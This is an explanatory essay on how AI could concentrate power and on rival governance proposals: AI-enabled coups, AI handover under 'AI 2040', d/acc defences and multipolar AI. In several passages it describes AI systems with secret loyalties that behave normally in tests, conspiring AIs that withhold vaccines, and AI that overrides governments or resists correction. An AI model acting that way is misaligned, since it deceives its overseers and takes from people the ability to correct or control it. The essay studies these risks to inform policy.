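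The institution first has to record its aims. Written constitutions do this poorly, because later judges and officials reinterpret them. An institution with AGI could instead store a mind that understands what the founders wanted, either an AI system or, if the technology existed, a digital copy of a founder's brain. When a new case came up, officials could start the mind and ask it.

The record must also survive. Computers already protect data with error correction, which uses redundant information to detect and repair damage. The simplest method is to keep three copies of each digit and use the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, the chance that at least two of the three change is about three in a trillion. More copies and more frequent checks reduce that chance further, and storing copies far apart protects against fires, earthquakes and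 wars. Human traditions have no comparable protection, since each generation learns its values anew and somewhat differently.

AI systems would then do the work of officials, police and soldiers. They would not age, and the institution could copy the ones that served it well. This would remove Caplan's succession problem, because the same kind of staff would keep pursuing the same aims after the founder died.

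A harder problem is that a system that keeps learning may drift, and come to interpret its aims differently or stop caring about them. If engineers could store an AI's goals separately from its knowledge, they would only need to protect one file. If the two are entangled, the institution would have to test its systems regularly, have unchanged copies supervise those that learn, and restore an earlier version when one drifts. It might even have to forbid some kinds of thought. That could be harmful, since a society sometimes needs new ideas to understand a new danger, but without competitors the institution could take its time.

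Finally, the institution must defeat anyone who wants to end it. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt it. Deliberate action has ended most regimes, so the second exception is a large one. Their argument therefore depends on the institution starting with overwhelming economic and military power, enough to detect and stop every serious opponent.

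The argument also assumes that AGI is possible and that its builders can make it pursue the aims they choose. Alignment research reduces the danger that AI systems will act against everyone's wishes, but if it succeeds, a dictator could also rely on those systems to carry out orders. A dictator with misaligned AI might still cause a catastrophe, but the outcome would probably not be what the dictator intended.

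Finnveden and colleagues' claim is about what would be feasible, not what is likely. The same methods could preserve a bill of rights as well as a tyranny. But a mistake in a permanent bill of rights would also be permanent, which is one reason Forethought wants the charter of its AGI project to be temporary.

### Taking power without followers

Someone has to gain power before they can lock in a regime. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might gain it, even in an established democracy. Its argument starts from the premise that rulers need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

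AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials would remove a check on the government, because people can refuse orders. *Liberty by Design* (Jordan Fisher, 2025) calls this power to refuse an "implicit guardrail", since no constitution spells it out. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under direct orders. Employees may reject an illegal task, or carry it out and later tell the press. A president might insist that military robots obey the president's office, and present this as ordinary civilian control of the armed forces. Legislators who replaced people with machines might not notice that they were also removing a limit on the government, because no law would have changed.

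Some AI systems might also have secret loyalties, behaving normally in tests and daily work but favouring one person or group when an opportunity arises. A company's chief executive could have engineers build this in, or ask an AI system to do it, which would leave fewer human witnesses. Once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to each successor. An army that bought these systems would unknowingly be adding forces loyal to that person or group.

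The other danger Davidson and colleagues describe is exclusive access. During an intelligence explosion, the leaders of one project might have AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and could run huge numbers of copies. They could use these systems to plan a coup before outsiders knew such abilities existed. A single central project increases this danger because its leaders would have no competitor with similar systems. A project shared by several governments is somewhat safer than a national one, provided each government can actually see what the systems are doing.

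Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each danger. Developers and governments should agree on rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, and military systems should refuse illegal orders. Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and strong security should stop staff from tampering with a model unnoticed. Several independent bodies should have access to powerful AI, so that no official or executive has it alone. Developers should also tell outsiders what their systems can do and how they use them.

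These safeguards depend on one another. A rule against helping with coups is useless if the people it is meant to stop can retrain the model, and an audit helps only to the extent that auditors can find well-hidden loyalties. In the Licensed Utopia scenario, detecting deception by AI took a scientific breakthrough. Sharing access does not require that breakthrough, but it gives more people the chance to misuse the systems.

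Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, doubts that an AI's good character could prevent a seizure of power. He does not want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself to leak secrets. He also thinks a system in a classified facility would have too little context to recognise that its task was part of a plot, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour. And he expects armed forces to demand systems that rarely refuse. His objection is stronger against AI whistleblowers than against narrow rules, because a system needs little context to refuse to fire on a parliament but may need a great deal to recognise why somebody wants a list of journalists' addresses.

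Barak would rather use AI to watch the people in power. An overseer could let an AI monitor read secret files and then erase its memory, which is impossible with a human inspector, and officials could not hide misconduct from it in a large volume of documents. Fisher also wants AI to support oversight, and thinks the system should be strong enough to survive the election of a would-be tyrant. He wants these changes made before very capable AI arrives, because afterwards citizens may no longer be able to insist on them.

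### Safety measures that narrow access

Barak applies the same worry to measures that governments and companies introduce for safety, such as reserving the most capable models for trusted users, keeping AI research secret or restricting open models. Each measure also widens the gap in power between people with access and people without it. He accepts restrictions that address specific, measurable risks but rejects broad ones based on hypothetical dangers.

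In one of Barak's scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic damage. The American government panics and, to make the country safer, keeps all new models from the public, so that only the laboratories and the security services have them. This helps to start an arms race, in which China stops releasing open models and begins a secret programme of its own. Both countries know less about each other's systems, and eventually one of them is tempted to strike first.

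Barak also questions whether secret use is safer than public use. National security and AI research are among the most dangerous uses of a model, though critics may say that a model too unreliable to release should serve only those purposes. A failure in secret use may also go unnoticed for longer than one that millions of people could see. If developers trust a model enough to let it help train its successor, he argues, they should be able to make a public version safe. He also thinks monitoring deters attackers better than refusals do. A North Korean intelligence officer loses little if an American model refuses to help, but risks a great deal if the request exposes the whole plan.

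This works less well for some dangers than for others. A company can monitor a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. A model may also be safe enough for a few hundred vetted researchers but dangerous among a billion users, because a single user could make a pandemic virus with it. Barak concedes this difference and is unsure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in biology. He sees limits on what models reveal about biological weapons as a way to gain time to develop better defences. Monitoring a billion users would also create a new store of private information. Barak proposes letting only AI monitors see it, under clear rules about what they may report and how long they may keep it, but somebody would have to write those rules and could change them.

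A halt to AI development could concentrate power too. The inspections needed to enforce it might have to be very intrusive, and companies that were ahead when it began might stay ahead, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured states that had already tested a bomb. Barak does not reject a halt on these grounds, and was pleasantly surprised that AI 2040, a detailed plan for slowing AI, would make research public and spread AI widely.

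### Limited authorities and unlimited companies

The simplest reply to Caplan is that a single authority need not be a tyranny, and Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a democratic world republic. It is harder to say whether such a republic would stay democratic. In a comment on Caplan's extracts at Econlib, a reader named Herb Kahler argued that a planned world federation would be safer than the empire that might otherwise emerge, because its constitution would divide power and a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse and no army to take over. Another reader answered that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. AI also weakens Kahler's point about the army, because a federation that policed AI development would need some means of force, and automated police could serve a despot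 almost as well as soldiers.

Caplan's objection applies less to an authority with narrow powers. If an international body could only license large training runs, countries would keep their own armies, laws and elections. People could still emigrate, and the leaders of a dictatorship could see that others lived better. The body could become dangerous if it gained control of superintelligence, or if its inspectors began looking for dissidents as well as chips. 80,000 Hours warns that totalitarians might capture a global institution without force, just as they have taken over democracies from within. They would gain less by capturing an institution with narrower powers.

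Tyranny could also arise without a central authority. Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how competition could produce an oligarchy. In his scenario, governments that want economic growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy other industries, until they control much of the world economy and work closely with the security services. They could then cut off a country that displeased them, which would affect it much like a national strike. As in gradual disempowerment, elites would depend less on other people, so they would have less reason to pay for schools or tolerate elections.

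Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme. Its first part also requires the leading companies to stay well ahead, because customers could otherwise switch to a cheaper rival. But elites could stop depending on other people even if many companies sold AI, and Carvalho thinks that could break democratic institutions. Competition policy, which he considers a critical tool, needs a government strong enough to break up companies. So one plausible defence against private tyranny is to give governments more power, at least within their own countries.

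A dictator could also take over a powerful country without ruling the world. 80,000 Hours suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half the world's countries as autocracies. Very capable AI will therefore probably reach some autocratic governments, whether or not a world authority is created.

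### Permanent tyranny and extinction

The remaining reply to Caplan is that people might recover from a terrible government but not from extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is quoted in the older 80,000 Hours profile, calls a dystopia a "dark age" if humanity's chances of a good future are still intact when it ends. If the dystopia has destroyed almost all of those chances, he classes it as an existential catastrophe, as he does extinction. Such a dystopia does not have to last for ever, since a regime might fall after ten thousand years and leave a civilisation too damaged to recover.

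How much a risk of tyranny should count against a central authority therefore depends on the chance of recovery and on how bad a permanent tyranny would be. The table shows how many percentage points an authority would have to take off the risk of extinction to make up for adding one percentage point to the risk of a world tyranny. For simplicity, it counts a tyranny that people recover from as no loss, which greatly understates the suffering.

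| How bad an unrecoverable tyranny is | No chance of recovery | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as extinction | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| As bad as extinction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Twice as bad as extinction | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The required reduction varies by a factor of forty, so two people could agree on how likely each disaster is and still disagree about whether to create the authority. If Finnveden and colleagues are right about what AI could do, recovery from a tyranny with AGI might be far less likely than recovery from past tyrannies. Past regimes fell because people died, changed their minds or lost wars, and AI might prevent all three.

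People also disagree about whether permanent tyranny would be better than extinction. Carvalho writes that "AI oligarchy and tyranny may not be much better than AI Armageddon". 80,000 Hours thinks permanent totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse, because millions or billions of people would be trapped with very little hope. Someone who thinks most lives under such a regime would still be worth living will consider extinction worse, since it ends those lives and prevents any later ones, but someone who thinks most of them would be filled with terror may conclude the opposite. The older 80,000 Hours profile adds that a regime might also rule over digital minds, which may be able to suffer. Rebellion could be even harder for them, because their rulers could reset the whole simulation to a moment before losing control.

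Ord's term "potential" does not settle the disagreement, because how much of it a tyranny would destroy depends on what a good future would contain. Someone who values self-government above everything might think a mild and prosperous dictatorship would destroy nearly all of it, while someone who mainly wants people to be healthy and content might think it would destroy rather little. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk of tyranny, but is unsure how to weigh the two.

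## Proposals to give AI systems final authority

Much of the fear of a world authority is about the people who would run it, so some writers propose giving its most dangerous powers to AI systems. They call this a handover rather than a takeover because people would choose it while they still could. Other writers consider rule by AI a catastrophe even if the AI treats people well.

The case for a handover assumes that researchers have solved alignment. The worst remaining dangers then come from people. A government might secretly break a treaty on AI, a general might stage a coup, or a president might start a nuclear war. Any person or committee strong enough to prevent these acts could also commit them. A trustworthy AI could hold the same powers without misusing them, and it would not die and leave them to a worse successor. Forethought and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising left open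 how to hold the winner of an AI race to promises it made before winning. An AI that no government could overrule might be able to enforce those promises.

Scott Alexander defends this view in the essay *Against Against Handover*. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026), Alexander rejects "successionism", the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. "Handoverism" puts human interests first, but holds that putting aligned AI systems in control may serve those interests best. Alexander describes five versions of handoverism. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, in *Handing over humanity* (2026), reads him as favouring the most sweeping of these, "God", in which people ask a fully aligned AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

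### Sovereignty and policy in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a more limited handover. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the last stage, AI systems take over what Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while people keep the "policy layer". Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, but the essay gives only his own views.

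The sovereignty layer contains the powers that people could use to cause an irreversible disaster. Alexander's main example is nuclear weapons. If someone staged a coup and tried to launch missiles for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. The AI systems would also have the final say when a government wanted to break the agreement on AI or was secretly cheating on it. The policy layer covers day-to-day government, which the American president and China's leader would still run. Conventional armies, police forces and emergency powers are harder to assign to either layer.

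A veto would be enough for the nuclear example. If both the president and an AI had to approve a launch, neither could start a nuclear war alone, and the worst a misaligned AI could do with its veto would be to stop the country from retaliating. But to stop a government from cheating on the agreement by secretly training a forbidden model, an AI would have to search places the government wants to hide and disable what it found there. That would take spies and some kind of force, and AI systems with enough of both could also overthrow the government.

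Alexander expects AI systems to leave policy to people because the systems would be fully aligned, but no court or army could force them to. They would also have to decide which decisions to leave to people. Suppose a president postpones an election after a terrorist attack and the legislature calls this a coup. The AI would help determine who governs whether it intervened or not. The Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of a secular constitution, overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 after deciding that the country was in danger. An aligned AI might have much better judgement, but it would also decide for itself when to act.

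People might also stop using the powers they kept. In *AI 2040*, voters and politicians rely on AI forecasters to tell them which policies will work. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans still have jobs, according to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people would need to keep their decision-making institutions to be able to take power back. The commenter doubts this would be enough, because the institutions could waste away even if nobody abolished them.

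The division does not last long in the story. Soon after the handover, the AI systems start an intelligence explosion, and the resulting superintelligences help to plan humanity's long-term future "in consultation with human governments", a much weaker role for governments than control over policy. Alexander says the quick timing is only for the sake of the narrative, and that people should let the AI systems take until 2100 if they want that long to be sure of their work.

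### What would have to be proved first

Alexander wants people to be very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned before handing over any authority. In the scenario, developers pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human minds. They do not yet trust these systems, so they keep them in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Developers must first get the systems to do alignment research honestly. The systems can then put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem. Ideally, this work would replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI that researchers could prove to be aligned, or at least corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown. Superintelligence would need a further proof, because a method that works for human-level systems might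 fail for more capable ones.

Ordinary testing could not provide this certainty. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and real coups and nuclear crises are far too rare for that. Simulated crises would help only if the system behaved the same way in power as in tests, and the AI systems in the Loss of Control scenario did not. A mathematical proof would show only that the system meets someone's written definition of "aligned", which could be wrong.

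Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), expects people who work with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably to give up building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to accept it. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's writers concedes that the AI systems would need to be good at philosophy, which may be very difficult to achieve, and wishes the team had thought about this more carefully. The plan relies on this ability when, for example, it forbids torture and slavery in future space settlements but leaves superintelligence to help work out exactly what those words cover.

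Rodriguez and Cox say the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers never solved alignment. But Alexander expects the agreement between the two countries to become harder to maintain after a decade or two, so officials would face growing pressure to declare the problem solved.

How long to wait before a handover depends on the risk of waiting and the risk of handing over. Suppose, for illustration, that human control carries a 0.2% chance of irreversible catastrophe each year, or about 18% over a century. An immediate handover with a 5% chance of going wrong would be safer than a century of human control. But if ten more years of research would cut the 5% to 1%, waiting those ten years would be safer still, with a total risk of about 3%. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique and improve the plan, would prefer a slower handover than the one in the story. Mowshowitz agrees, and reports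 that the plan's writers do too.

### Governing society or completing a task

In November 2026 the idea became a public dispute among AI companies. Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and she did not say how many employees agree. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her estimate is an impression rather than a survey result.

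Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Supporters of handing over decisions point to self-driving cars and argue that people should drive less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers. This comparison is weakest for the highest-stakes decisions, because cars make millions of trips, so engineers can count the crashes and withdraw a bad model, but nobody could collect a similar record for an AI that governs.

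Rival executives rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", Amanda Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Altman's colleague Dean Ball had already criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry in a Harvard lecture, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this view because they think AI control is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

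Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task from beginning to end. His examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its story. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from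 more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

Amodei's distinction is clear for cars, because the passenger chooses the destination and a regulator can take the car off the road, but it is much less clear for the sovereignty layer. Guarding missiles against unlawful orders sounds like a task, but if no one can appeal the AI's decisions, the AI decides which orders are lawful. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains another hard case, a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Software could carry out that task, but it is also much of what governments do. Whether people can inspect and reverse an AI's decisions may therefore matter more than whether its work is called a task.

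Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. The company was not yet using the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

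A model that followed this code could not do the job that *AI 2040* gives to AI. If a president planning a coup had the authority to shut down the AI guarding the missiles, the AI would have to comply. But if the AI could refuse, a president with good evidence that it was misaligned could not shut it down.

### Consent and correction

Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or where most of humanity would consent to one. *AI 2040* is vulnerable to this objection because the United States and China run the agreement, while other countries are what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A worldwide referendum could fix part of the problem, but a handover would also bind people born after the vote, whereas voters who create a court or a central bank can later change its powers.

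Defenders could fairly reply that most people never consented to the present arrangement either, in which a few leaders could start a nuclear war that kills billions. But nuclear states can still disarm, and their citizens can press them to. In the reply that Castro quotes, Amodei set the standard that neither efficiency nor security can justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". The sovereignty layer is justified on grounds of security, so it would fail this standard unless people had freely chosen it. Williams describes a handover as extremely unpopular with the public, which suggests that people would not choose it now.

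Correction is harder to arrange than consent. If people made the AI corrigible, whoever had the right to correct it would hold the final authority, so a person would again have powers that no person should have. As a compromise, a large majority of governments could be allowed to change or remove the AI, much as Forethought would divide a model's weights among the founders of its project. This rule would prevent any single leader from taking control and protect people from honest mistakes in the AI's design. But a misaligned system that had only pretended to accept the rule could ignore the vote once it controlled the weapons.

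In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that a handover is unwanted, but he thinks every alternative he has heard of, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, the objections from consent and correction support a ban more than they support human rule over superintelligent systems.

### Who chooses the values

A few people would still hold power after a handover if they chose the AI's goals. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. The figure is very rough because it comes from gut estimates and a simple model. Most of the risk involves a head of government. If such a group wrote the goals of the AI that guards the missiles, the AI would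 protect the group's rule.

In *AI 2040*, people spend years debating whether AI systems should follow governments or humanity's general will, or look for moral truths themselves. Alexander expects each country to give its AI systems its own values, or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The systems would then settle conflicts through bargaining that people could not understand. This spreads the choice of values more widely than letting a single founding group decide. But people would have to trust the result without being able to check it, as the two governments do when they accept the fraudulent treaty in *AI 2027*.

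Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, had longer to think, had become more like the people they hoped to be, and had worked through their differences together. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, someone who picks box A, wrongly believing that it contains a diamond, in one sense wants box B, where the diamond is. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. The proposal is meant to stop programmers from imposing their own values and to leave room for moral progress. Yudkowsky has since said that nobody should attempt it with the first advanced AI they build.

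Yudkowsky's proposal would give AI more authority than the sovereignty layer does. In *AI 2040*, people's present decisions stand unless they threaten a disaster, while an AI following his proposal could overrule a decision that people would later regret. Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A* discuss a standard objection, that someone who had thought for a thousand years might want things that seem alien to the person who started. One suggests asking what those future selves would do to help the present person, and acting only where many simulated futures agree.

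Obeying people's present wishes also has risks. Another commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* expects religious believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and expects the practice to spread as people imitate one another and compete to show loyalty. Beliefs could then become locked in without any ruler ordering it. Yudkowsky's AI might disregard such an instruction and work out what the believers would want if they knew more. But somebody would first have to decide what counts as knowing more, and believers and atheists might disagree about whether losing faith is a mistake or a form of learning.

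## Proposals to spread power among many people, firms and AI systems

Whoever writes the goals of an AI with final authority keeps much of that authority. Some writers would therefore give final authority to no person, world body or AI. They still have to answer the argument about the fifty firms, in which one careless or malicious party is enough to cause a disaster. Most of them rely on better defences to make most attacks fail, and on rivals of similar strength to stop anyone who tries to dominate the rest. These aims can conflict, because spreading powerful AI widely gives a would-be tyrant more rivals but also gives terrorists better tools.

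### Defences that need no ruler

The best-known plan of this kind comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared digital record that no single party controls). Buterin (2023) argued in *My techno-optimism* that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that companies seeking profit will not automatically develop the right ones. He calls his programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. The name is a response to "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), a movement to speed up technology in general.

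Buterin uses geography to argue that easy defence favours freedom. He thinks mountains helped Switzerland keep a political system that leaves much power to its cantons, while no similar system developed on the open steppes of Eurasia, which are easy to invade. Communities have less need of a strong protector when they can easily defend themselves. Where attack is easy, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest. Mountains have also sheltered warlords, so easy defence probably helps free government without guaranteeing it.

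The table lists some of the defences he favours. The last column, which is partly inference, gives the kind of coercion or dependence each defence could make less necessary.

| Area | Defences | What they could make less necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Satellite internet, and tools for living without long supply chains | Dependence on distant suppliers and emergency rationing |
| Biological | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines that local facilities can make | Compulsory restrictions during a pandemic |
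| Cyber | Secure phones and operating systems, mathematical proofs that software is safe | Surveillance to catch individual hackers |
| Information | Scam detectors, prediction markets, fact-checking notes that users of differing politics approve | Censorship |

Partly in reply to Bostrom's case for policing and global governance, Buterin (2025) writes in *My response to AI 2027* that he would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that no single power can watch everybody in a world without a dominant power, and that a strong AI could capture a centralised defence system and use it to attack.

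In the same essay, Buterin estimates how much biological defences could reduce the spread of an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut it by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by 3, and strengthening the immune system by 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, though Buterin gives a range of about 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, so outbreaks would die out, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading.

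The estimate also depends on nearly everyone adopting the defences. If half of all infections happened in buildings without the new air equipment, the factor of 4 would fall to 1.6 and the total from 18 to about 7. A patient who would otherwise infect 15 people with a new virus would still infect two. The defences would not stop such a virus, but they would slow it and give doctors time to make a vaccine.

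Protective technologies also need funding. A company that filters its air protects everyone its workers later meet, but it bears the whole cost. Buterin accepts that d/acc makes funding harder, because avoiding central control rules out many ordinary ways of making money from an invention. He wants communities to fund this work through quadratic funding, which tops up private donations from a common pool and favours projects with many donors over those with a few rich ones. Critics say quadratic funding turns into a popularity contest.

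In one of Buterin's own experiments with quadratic funding, donors could pay to take money away from projects they considered harmful, and many people hated it. He concluded that decentralised groups find it much harder to respond to harmful things than to support good ones. This matters for AI because a decentralised world would have to do something about the fiftieth firm unless the world's defences could withstand whatever that firm released.

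Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* applies d/acc to the scenario's race ending, in which an AI kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the story gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings. These defences would not have to be perfect, because an already powerful AI might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

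The defences in Buterin's reply would work only if the leading AI did not control every police force and army, could not hack every country's defences at once, and did not dominate public information so completely that nobody tried to resist. They would also need at least one strong AI outside the conspiracy, because the defences would come from AI. In the race ending, the best American and Chinese systems are conspiring, and they could withhold a vaccine or supply a bad one.

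### Evidence from computer security

Buterin admits he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. As long as only attackers have an AI that is very good at finding bugs, they will find many. Once everybody has one, developers can use it to find bugs before releasing their software. He expects bugs to survive in software where safety matters little, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

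Part of this has begun to happen. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its AI, Claude, working with a partner called Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

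A computer can check a proof like this no matter who wrote it, so people could accept one from an AI they don't trust. That partly answers the worry that conspiring AIs would sabotage defences. Somebody must still confirm that the proof covers the right property, since a program proven never to crash may still send a password to the wrong person. The project is good evidence that secure software is getting cheaper, but Buterin's case for d/acc was already strongest there, and no equivalent proof exists for a vaccine.

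AI has helped attackers too. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

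Both sides can use this finding. Open models did help attackers, as people who want to restrict them predicted. But potential victims could have stopped nearly all these attacks themselves, without anybody deciding who may use AI. It is less certain that they will, because many organisations put off basic security for years. If AI makes attempted attacks ten times as common, defenders have to stop nine-tenths of the attacks that used to succeed to keep the damage at the same level. The finding is also weak evidence about pandemic viruses, because most victims of a cyberattack recover, while a virus might have to escape only once to cause a pandemic.

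Progress in AI could also undermine some of the defences. Vitalik Buterin is concerned that AI may weaken the cryptography that protects encrypted messages and digital assets (reported in Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). This would hurt d/acc more than most plans, because d/acc relies on cryptography to let people prove things to one another without trusting a central institution.

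### What Buterin would still restrict

Some AI safety researchers told Buterin that AGI might be only three years away and superintelligence another three years after that, which would leave too little time to build all these defences. He considered this the most compelling objection to his first essay, so in *d/acc* he discussed legal liability and a temporary cut in compute as ways to slow dangerous AI.

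Under liability rules, people harmed by an AI system could sue its users, the companies that offer it as a service, or its developers. Buterin especially favors liability for users, because it would encourage tools that follow a person's intentions over systems that act on their own. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. But nobody could sue after human extinction, and liability does little to restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

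If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could only keep all of them running or let all of them stop. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

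Any one of the three bodies could halt industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign, so even d/acc includes a small central authority. That authority could not favour a company or exempt an army, because its only power applies to everyone at once, but any of the bodies could threaten to withhold its signature to get something else it wanted. The scheme also needs inspectors to make sure that no factory leaves out the lock.

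Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, because a task that requires a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. They only make sense if people use the extra time to build defences. In later remarks reported by Coinlive, he said that AGI in eight years would be safer than AGI in four, and that a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. He is unsure whether humanity can make that choice.

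In nine small Twitter polls, Buterin asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by a decade for everybody or monopolised by one group with a decade's head start. The groups included companies, governments and international bodies, and delay won every time. People who answer Buterin's polls probably distrust central power more than most, so the result shows little about the general public.

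### Many AIs of similar strength

Defence is easier if no AI is far ahead of the rest. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), compares a future with one supreme AI ("monotheism") to a future with many AIs of roughly equal power ("polytheism"). The makers of a single supreme AI have to align it correctly at the first attempt, whereas the makers of many AIs can learn from failures. Millidge doubts that alignment researchers in 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without first seeing it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked fairly well. A misaligned AI among many might also be containable, as criminals are in a mostly law-abiding society.

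This future requires any AI's lead over its rivals to be short relative to how fast AIs improve. Suppose the leading AI is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as that rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 90 times.

Millidge thinks the slower rates are more likely because training a successor often takes three to six months, new data centres and power supplies take longer, and the returns to AI research seem to diminish. But Millidge leans only weakly against an abrupt intelligence explosion, since an AI might learn new skills without retraining, or improve the software around it much faster than the model itself. An explosion would also be possible with three-month training runs if each new model were vastly better than the last.

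A small lead could still grow, because a stronger AI can gather resources faster. Millidge expects the weaker AIs to combine against it, as players of strategy games usually do when one gets too far ahead. If strengths add up, two rivals together can match a leader 1.4 times as strong as each of them, but a leader 90 times as strong would be stronger than a coalition of 80. Strengths would not add up at all in some contests, such as codebreaking, where ninety mediocre people may never break a code that one brilliant person can.

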